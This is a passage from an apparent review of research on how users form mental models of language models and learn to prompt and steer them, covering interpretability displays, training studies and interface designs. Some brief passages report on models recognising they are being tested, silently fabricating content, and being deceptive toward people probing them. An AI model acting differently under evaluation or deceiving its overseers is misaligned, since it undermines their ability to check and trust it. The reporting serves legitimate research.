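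The highlight marked only the line above the faulty one, so the developer still had to read the example and recognise the mistake. But that is much easier than searching a long prompt without knowing where to start.

Tenney and colleagues warn that most methods of this kind don't causally predict what a model will do. A dark highlight is a reason to try editing a passage, but the edit may not help. In another of their cases, a model got a maths problem wrong, and the highlights were spread over many numbers. Removing some notes from the prompt made the highlights concentrate on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

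The tool can add up the scores of tokens to show the influence of a word, sentence or paragraph. This makes the scores for long prompts readable and fits with Hong and Roth's finding that the most influential sentence helped an observer predict a model's answers while the most influential word did not. But adding scores favours long passages. A 20-word sentence with a score of 0.1 per word gets a total of 2, twice that of a single word with a score of 1, even if changing that one word would fix the answer.

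Tenney and colleagues provide examples but no user study. Research on earlier systems gives some reason for caution. *PatchLens* cites a study in which people believed that highlighted text had caused a result when the model had not relied on it.

Highlighting also can't show users what they left out of a prompt. If a user asks for a toast for Taylor without mentioning Taylor's retirement and gets a bland speech, the tool might highlight "toast" and "Taylor", but it couldn't show that the user should have included the retirement.

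### Putting activations into words

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words for a program that identifies fake reviews. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations of AI systems made people feel they understood more and raised their trust. Both results are about how people felt, and a fluent but false explanation could have the same effect.

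*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to turn activations into text. One language model writes a description of a set of activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together, so that the descriptions improve as the reconstructions get closer to the original activations.

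A description can contain false statements and still produce a good reconstruction, just as an artist may draw a recognisable face from four correct details and one invented one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar warning from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and points out that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful.

Other tests can check particular statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the method's developers checked descriptions suggesting that a model recognised it was being tested. They made test prompts more realistic and pushed the model's activations towards or away from this recognition, and the descriptions changed as expected. These checks show that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show that the descriptions explain that state correctly.

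In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal that a model had been misled by a hint or had silently made something up. Their changes to the method improved the results and reduced false claims, but longer training made some results worse. Detecting silent fabrication would be very useful to the WildChat users who received invented summaries of web pages. But Huang and colleagues report that the users of such tools are so far mainly expert auditors, and no published study seems to have tested whether these descriptions help ordinary people write prompts.

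The closest user studies from 2026 tested simpler ways of making a model's internals readable. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used an AI model to caption technical diagrams of a language model's components. Participants clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones, but that preference is weak evidence that they learned to predict or direct the model.

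*PatchLens* uses the logit lens, which shows which tokens a layer's activations are closest to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of the concept "CAT" emerging in a middle layer before the model produces any output. In *PatchLens*, learners can also move activations from one prompt to another by dragging cells. Llama normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" if a learner drags in a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

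The study compared *PatchLens* with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model, with 61 participants who had no formal background in AI. On a 13-question test, the *PatchLens* group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. That difference could be due to chance, but the *PatchLens* group did no better despite seeing the activations. Its members still rated their understanding at least as highly as the other group did. On average, their self-ratings were slightly above their scores, while the other group's were below theirs.

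The *PatchLens* group wrote far more prompts, and 21 of its 32 members wrote at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Several adapted questions from the tutorial. One had learned that a model has access only to the text it is given, and checked this by telling the model they had mentioned their mother's name the day before and asking for it. Testing a belief directly like this is a good habit for anyone learning to prompt. But the tutorial had supplied 18 prompts and encouraged people to try their own, so it may have contributed more to the prompt writing than the view of the activations did. The participants were also exploring a model, and the study didn't measure whether they got better results from a chatbot afterwards.

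### From a display to a different prompt

A user can understand all these displays and still not know what to type next. Each leaves a different gap:

| Display | What a user might learn | What they would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trait wheel | The chatbot scores 60% for sycophancy | What a 60% reply looks like, and which sentence in the prompt is responsible |
| TalkTuner | The model takes the user for a woman | Whether this changed the answer, and which fact to state to correct it |
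| Highlighted prompt | An example about onion soup had a strong influence | Whether editing the example changes the answer, and whether the prompt lacks something |
| Activations in words | The model may have invented a source | Whether the description is true, and whether a different prompt or a different tool would help |

TalkTuner comes closest to showing users how to improve their prompts, because they can change what the model assumes about them and compare the answers. If the answer improves, they know which fact about themselves to include next time, even in a chatbot without a dashboard.

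The trait wheel could do something similar for system prompts. Karny and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that affect the scores. Since the scores are available before the chatbot replies, software could also remove one sentence at a time and score each shortened prompt. Suppose a prompt scores 60% for sycophancy and 70% for empathy, but 20% and 68% without the sentence "Always support the user's decisions". The user would then know which sentence to rewrite and that the change should reduce empathy only slightly.

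Even this comparison could mislead, because shorter prompts tend to get stronger scores regardless of content. The software would have to replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length. The user would still need to read some replies from both versions to see whether the flattery had gone.

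## Experiments that change users' beliefs before they start

Researchers can also teach people something about a model before they use it, then measure how they prompt and what results they get. The teaching can explain how the model works, change how good people expect it to be, or give practical rules for writing prompts. The best evidence that teaching improves results comes from a 30-person trial of one practical rule, which is to state every requirement.

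### Explaining how a system works

The idea that explanations help people control software is older than chatbots. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use AuPair, an internet radio service, for five days. A user named an artist, and AuPair played similar music. The user could correct it by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, or telling it to prefer garage rock or skip the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how AuPair determined which artists were similar and where it got the words that described them.

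This knowledge should have helped users steer AuPair, because someone who knew how it compared artists could work out that a rare word like "Merseybeat" would work better than a common one like "oldies". The group with the extra lesson understood AuPair better on the first day and five days later. The other group's understanding didn't improve significantly with use, but their confidence in that understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the group that had the lesson.

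The lesson didn't clearly give people better playlists, since satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.129). Kulesza and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because people whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, and they spent less time using it. But improvement explained only 7% of the variation in those answers, and people's understanding may have improved because their adjustments worked.

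Kulesza and colleagues reply that people who made more adjustments also improved more, but only in the group that had the lesson. The lesson may therefore have helped people learn from their adjustments. The music library could also have hidden a benefit, because it covered only about 5,300 artists and some users couldn't get the music they wanted however well they understood AuPair.

Rismani and colleagues tested a similar explanation with a language model. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Participants could press Tab to see up to five suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5 for continuing the letter, and could type instructions into a box to steer the suggestions.

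Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which gave them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video designed to give them a structural one. The longer video also explained that a language model generates the suggestions, that software filters them, and that the words in the letter and the instruction box affect them. To see who checked the suggestions, the researchers had the software put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five.

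They expected the structural group to steer the assistant more and leave fewer errors. These were some of the results:

| Average | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the assistant (out of 7) | 5.17 | 6.08 | 0.002 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |
| Instructions per 100 words of the letter | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.726 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
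| Accepted suggestions with mistakes, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |

The structural group also left more errors in the finished letters, according to Grammarly (t(46) = −2.316, d = 0.67). The researchers used a one-sided test even though they had predicted the opposite result, but the difference would also be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.025). If error counts varied about equally in both groups, the gap is roughly two extra corrections in a 300-word letter. The two groups' letters received similar ratings for relevance, flow and tone.

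Knowing how the assistant worked had little effect on the prompts. Both groups wrote about the same number of instructions, and the same kinds. A few people in the structural group wrote more detailed instructions, such as a request to weave in their roles in higher education and mental health, while others typed "highlight digital skills".

Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted it too much. The evidence for this is thin. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant at the stricter threshold of 0.01, which the researchers set because they were comparing five ratings. Both groups noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Someone choosing at random would have accepted a flawed suggestion 40% of the time, so both groups were avoiding many of them.

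Chance could plausibly explain the main result. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed, with 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted being flawed, compared with 11% for the structural group. Assuming the pilot had four people in each group, combining its results with the main study's would shrink the gap in flawed acceptances from 8.0 percentage points to 5.3.

The functional group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). Participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves, so some of the extra errors could be their own. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.073). They report no such adjustment for errors in the finished letters.

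The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations do harm, but nothing in it suggests that this one helped. The explanation may have failed to help because it had little to do with the problem people faced. The topics listed for the longer video include the filtering of suggestions but not the step that added mistakes. Someone who has just learned that software filters the suggestions might reasonably expect them to contain fewer mistakes.

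### Telling people how good the model is

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) changed people's expectations without explaining how a model works. They randomly assigned each of 162 people to one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced the model by name and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants, oversold the model for another third (for instance, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it for the rest.

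Before using their model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Participants then used the model to reproduce a picture, write a message about a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. This narrowed the gap in ratings but did not close it, even though the oversold group had weaker models on average. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their ratings changed, but the quality of their work did not.

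The groups also prompted differently, mainly in the task with the initials. Oversold participants sent more messages. These were shorter and closer together, and more of them were orders. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and treated the task more as joint work. Oversold participants also submitted phrases that were closer to the model's own wording.

Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to what people had read about the model, but the differences may also come partly from the models people used. Two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. Someone with a weak model may send many short messages because the answers are poor. Comparing only people who used the middle models would separate the two explanations, because they include readers of each kind of description.

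The analysis of quality did account for the true model. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and each step up in the model's true capability raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the model's described capability raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.276). The plausible range for the description's effect is about −0.11 to 0.39, so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-5's scores agreed only weakly with people's, although people agreed with each other no better.

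The two styles of prompting may have worked about equally well. Expectations matter more when the task is to accept or reject an answer, because the user's trust then decides the result. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One explained next-token prediction, described ChatGPT's limits and gave tips for using it. The other was a short general introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half the recommendations were wrong.

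| Average | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Across both kinds of puzzle, students who read the full text made the right choice about the advice 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so reading it had not made them better judges. Students who rejected wrong advice also usually failed to find the right answer, choosing another wrong one in 47 of 69 cases across both groups.

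Students spent only about four minutes on the full text. It combined an explanation of how ChatGPT works with warnings and tips, so the result can't show which part made them wary. Students said they knew more about how ChatGPT works, but Puppart and Aru did not test their knowledge.

Users can also have expectations about what a model is for. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* describes a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Training that presented AI as a "thought partner" was associated with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range. Requiring pairs of employees to follow a set procedure for using the AI together was associated with lower quality and far fewer documents, which suggests that telling people exactly how to work with an AI can be worse than letting them decide for themselves.

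### Teaching people to write prompts

Lessons in prompting usually cover techniques such as giving the model a role or including examples. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether beginners would gain more from learning to say exactly what they want. They randomly assigned 30 people to one of two 40-minute training sessions. The comparison group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on standard techniques and then practised with ChatGPT.

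The other group practised only stating requirements. They saw a finished program, such as a version of Tetris, and described what it should do while a tutoring chatbot hinted at anything they had missed or got wrong. The software could also show them the result of a vague requirement. If someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces, they might see a game in which pieces moved upwards.

Before and after training, everyone wrote prompts to recreate another simple game and a specialised chatbot, such as a travel adviser. Their score was the average of the percentage of requirements they stated correctly and the percentage of wanted features that appeared in the model's output. The requirements group's score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the comparison group's rose by about 1 percentage point. The requirements group improved because they left out fewer requirements, 3.2 per person instead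 of 5.6. Their wrong or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7 per person.

During training, the requirements group never saw how a model responded to their prompts. The software based its feedback on experts' list of correct requirements. The comparison group did see ChatGPT respond to their prompts, which Ma and colleagues thought might give them a better mental model of it, but they barely improved. Nobody tested either group's understanding of the model, but the result suggests that people can learn to write much better prompts without learning much about how a language model behaves.

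Half of the score measured exactly what the training taught, which favours the requirements group. However, people who stated more of the requirements also tended to get better output. Ma and colleagues ran everyone's prompts through a program that rewrites prompts, and the comparison group still did not catch up. A newer model, o3-mini, followed the stated requirements more closely, but users still needed to state them.

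As in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues, participants copied something that already existed, so the test didn't measure whether the training helps people decide what they want.

A shorter lesson had a less certain effect. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) gave engineering students a 45-minute lesson on a template for requesting a small piece of code, in which the prompt describes the input, the output and how one becomes the other, then adds an example. The comparison group spent the same amount of time learning to read code step by step. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to one lesson or the other and analysed results from 55 students.

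In the test, students saw pairs of inputs and outputs and had to prompt a model to write code that would turn each input into its output. Software scored them on whether the code worked, not on how the prompt looked. Students who learned the template improved by 10.8 percentage points and the others by 1.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and plausible effects range from no benefit to solving about one and a half more problems out of eight. Only the template group had practised on problems like those in the test, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

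Confidence rose much more than performance. The template group became 35.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The group that learned to read code gained 21.9 points, although it solved hardly any more problems. Either lesson would have looked successful if students had been asked only whether they felt better at prompting.

Changes in users' prompts are better evidence than their confidence, but they don't show that the results improved. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) reports that beginners made more organised and precise requests after training. *Prompt Coach* (2026) compared scores for software developers' prompts before and after tutoring, and asked the developers whether they believed their new prompts could lead to better code, which is a weaker test than running the code.

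Many school lessons combine an explanation of how language models work with practice in using them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied such a lesson with 116 pupils in a French school, most of them aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of the pupils learned how language models generate text and why the models make mistakes. They also predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The other 40 had no workshop.

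Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop used the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers averaged 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29 for the others (p = 0.040).

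The workshop may have helped pupils rewrite prompts they doubted more than it helped them spot bad ones. Pupils who attended were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones than pupils who did not. But when pupils who had not attended replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they kept it. Pupils who had attended saw no similar drop, perhaps because they had practised checking a prompt against the goal of the task.

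These results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, the groups may have differed in science ability, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the practice. A better test would teach one group how models work for two hours, have a second group spend two hours writing and revising prompts, and then compare the two groups' answers.

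These studies also don't show whether the benefits last, because the longest gap between a prompting lesson and its test was two days. *Using Generative AI Well* (2026) is the registration of a longer Swiss trial, which runs until the end of 2028. Researchers are randomly assigning schools to a brief training in using generative AI and will measure students' apprenticeship applications, their performance in mock interviews and what they do after compulsory school.

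## Adapting the model or the interface to the user

Instead of training users, a designer can make a system fit the beliefs users already have, or reduce how much they need to predict. For example, someone who picks the better of two pictures doesn't have to predict what a new wording would produce.

### Choosing instead of rewording

Vafa and colleagues tried to narrow the steerability gap for images by letting users refine a picture through repeated choices. The user types one prompt to get the first picture. The software then offers two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. The next two variations are based on that choice.

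The image generator they used builds a picture from two lists of numbers, one random and one representing the prompt. The software makes a variation by adding random amounts to these numbers, and larger amounts change the picture more. Big changes help when the picture is far from what the user wants, but they are likely to spoil one that is nearly right.

Vafa and colleagues set the size of the changes with a rule trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the rule by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The rule depended on the round and on whether the user had just accepted a suggestion or kept the old picture. During training, a program stood in for the user and always picked the picture most similar to a goal image. The reward was the similarity of the final picture to that goal, but the goal was not an input to the rule.

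Vafa's team then recruited 500 people to reproduce pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small image generator from 2022. Everyone had five attempts. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, according to a computer's measure of similarity:

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Patterns on tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing among random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
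| Choosing among variations of a learned size | 74.2% | 70.7% |

Choosing with learned sizes beat rewriting by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the learning helped is less certain, because learned sizes beat random ones by 12 points for ordinary pictures, and that difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

The comparison also favoured choosing, because people who chose could keep a good picture, while those who rewrote prompts were scored on their last attempt even if an earlier one was better. Letting them return to their best picture, as they can in everyday use, would probably narrow the gap.

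Choosing is also less practical for long texts. Comparing two pictures takes seconds, but comparing two versions of a ten-page report could take longer than correcting one.

### Turning words into controls

A user who asks for a "funny" blog post has to guess how funny the result will be. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned words and phrases like this into controls inside the prompt. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter, "add a table" becomes an on-off switch, and the choice of which feature to compare becomes a menu.

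The slider works on the probability of each next token. The software calculates this probability with and without the word "funny" in the prompt, then scales the difference:

log p(token) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The slider sets λ between 0 and 3. Suppose a token has a 1% chance without "funny" in the prompt and a 2% chance with it. Its chance is 1% when λ is 0, 2% when λ is 1, and 8% when λ is 3, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. For counters and menus, the software changes the words in the prompt.

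Twelve daily users of language models tried both the controls and an ordinary chat. They had to recreate several versions of an email or an explanation, each with four target preferences, such as audience and tone. On average, they met 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with the chat (p = 0.036). The version with controls also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier drafts, so the difference can't be attributed to the controls alone.

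Participants rated how well they understood the effect of prompt changes on the output at 6.25 out of 7 with the controls and 3.25 with the chat. Zhang and colleagues did not check these ratings by asking participants to predict an output. One participant had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is", so people still had to learn what a slider's positions meant. But trying both ends of a slider is quick, and there is no similarly obvious way to explore the wordings that might make a text slightly funnier. Eight of the twelve participants still preferred an ordinary prompt for simple, well-defined tasks.

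### Matching what people expect of a conversation

Some users expect to ask a chatbot a precise question and get an answer at once, while others expect to start vaguely and answer follow-up questions. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) tested a system that tries to suit both. They published the study in 2025 as *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*.

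The system answered questions about claiming back the cost of business travel. It followed a tree of questions and answers that experts had written, and it used the user's wording to decide which questions to skip. The researchers randomly assigned people to this system or to one of two others built on the same tree. One asked every question on the way to an answer, and the other answered immediately. They analysed results from 63 people:

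| | Adaptive | Immediate answer | Every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 77% | 57% | 44% |
| Success when the answer depended on personal details | 58% | 25% | 23% |
| Average number of turns | 7.4 | 2.3 | 13.3 |

People's expectations of the adaptive system changed little with use, except that they became less likely to think they had to ask a specific question and more likely to expect a personalized answer. Users of the immediate-answer system largely stopped believing that it would help them clarify a vague question. Differences in trust were not significant.

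Vanderlyn and colleagues credit the adaptive system's success to its fit with users' mental models. This has some support, since people who expected several turns or a personalized answer did worse with the immediate-answer system than people who didn't. But the adaptive system could have done better without matching anyone's expectations. Some answers depended on details such as the length of a trip, and a system that asks only the necessary questions will do better than one that can't ask any or one that asks too many. Giving each person a system that deliberately matched or contradicted their expectations would separate the two explanations. The result also comes from a system that follows a dialogue tree with a fixed set of answers, which a general chatbot doesn't have.

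### Asking before answering

A general chatbot can ask questions too, but language models rarely do so unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also judged many clear ones ambiguous. When given only the question, even the models that asked most often asked for clarification only about 5% of the time. The models were old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

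Newer models also tend to answer before asking for clarification. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ambiguous questions and on requests for database queries and charts. A simulated user had a list of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Each model made about one wrong assumption per conversation.

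Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about anything ambiguous reduced wrong assumptions on the general-knowledge questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it increased repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and lengthened the average conversation from 1.9 turns to 4.2. A more careful instruction, which Dutta and colleagues refined using examples of both kinds of mistake, raised the share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question from 32% to 39%. Their simulated user always had a definite goal, so real conversations could go worse.

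Training may work better than instructions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that developers usually reward a model for its next reply, which favours answering over asking questions. They instead had a simulated user continue the conversation after each possible reply, and rewarded replies that led to a good result without making the user read and write too much.

They then had 201 people write a document with the trained model, the original small Llama model, or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4% less time. Users of the model with only the instruction took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the time saved may differ for people who can stop when they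 like.

The trained model still asked clarifying questions too often. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90%. One participant liked that it made "you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that such questions could help with the gulf of envisioning. Wu and colleagues did not check whether people included those things in their next prompt.

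### What people stop checking

When a chatbot asks good questions, people can become less careful with its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Its answers always matched the preferences they stated, but two of every three failed to meet a requirement in the written brief, for example by recommending a lock for self-installation that would take two weeks to arrive.

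| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because without questions the software chose among the preferences at random, which gave people more reason to ask for changes. Acceptance of correct and flawed answers rose by similar amounts, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general but no worse at telling good answers from bad.

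People who were asked questions accepted 60% of the flawed answers when the mistake concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, but 43% when it concerned another topic. People who were asked no questions accepted 39%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the chatbot has asked about it. They propose that software should run extra checks on those parts of an answer.

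Flawed answers were far more common in this experiment than users would hope for. If only one answer in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, then for every hundred answers, the questions would lead people to accept about 13 more correct ones and one more flawed one. That trade-off is good for restaurant bookings but could be bad for medical advice.

A system that is good at guessing what users mean also gives them fewer chances to learn when it fails. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that people trying AI agents built their mental models from outcomes, because the products gave them few clear cues beforehand. If a system misreads 30% of requests, a user who notices every misreading has a 97% chance of seeing at least one over ten tasks. If it misreads only 5%, the chance is 40%, so most users will finish ten tasks without seeing one. The more accurate system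 is still better for most purposes, but its users have less reason to expect the next mistake. No study reviewed here followed people long enough to show whether they become worse at predicting failures.

The risk is smaller when users can see the software's guess and reverse it. A slider shows how the software interpreted "funny", and someone choosing between two pictures can reject both. DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts out of sight, so users could neither see its guesses nor reverse them. A chatbot could write "I've assumed Taylor is a colleague" above the toast. The note would take a second to read and would show the user what to add next time.

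### A model that teaches users about itself

Kim and colleagues propose a system that adapts to its users and also improves their understanding. They call this agentic interpretability and compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student learns. It has three parts:

- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering an explanation the user didn't ask for or suggesting something to explore.
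- The explanation takes place over many turns, so the user can ask questions and the model can correct misunderstandings.
- The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and finds confusing, and uses it to help the user form a better picture of the model.

Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles that lead the player towards an idea no human has used. In prompting, a model might tell a user that it understands their code poorly and that adding the documentation to the system prompt would help.

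Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool if a model is uncooperative or deceptive, and they recommend examining the model's internals for safety-critical work. But they argue that most advanced models were not severely deceptive as of 2025, which gave people a chance to catch up in understanding them. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, because a deceptive model would struggle to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. This would help a laboratory but not ordinary users, who have access only to the conversation.

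Even when the model cooperates, a conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to raise, so it may miss important behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this too, and describe the loss of completeness as a trade-off for an explanation that suits the person. They suggest that the model write a summary at the end that people can check and share, but the summary would leave out any topic that didn't come up in the conversation.

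They consider evaluation the main difficulty. The user's replies are part of the method, so every conversation goes differently and it is hard to compare two methods fairly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that a model's fluent account of itself may not reflect how it actually works. Kim and colleagues agree that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, but argue that the user can find the reasons by trying hypothetical cases with the model.

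For evaluation, they suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, then testing whether real people can predict the model's behaviour or get it to do what they want. The stand-ins could mislead developers, because in Hong and Roth's experiment the language model's predictions often differed from people's.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the full proposal on users. *SimXAI* (2026) comes fairly close. In its study, people talked to AI agents to understand an AI model's decisions, but the agents explained a separate model, not themselves. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) has a similar name but aims to make statistical models easier for AI agents to read, and it leaves user studies for later. A direct test could give one group an hour with a model that teaches and another group an hour of ordinary use. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new prompts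 and write prompts of their own, with the teaching switched off.
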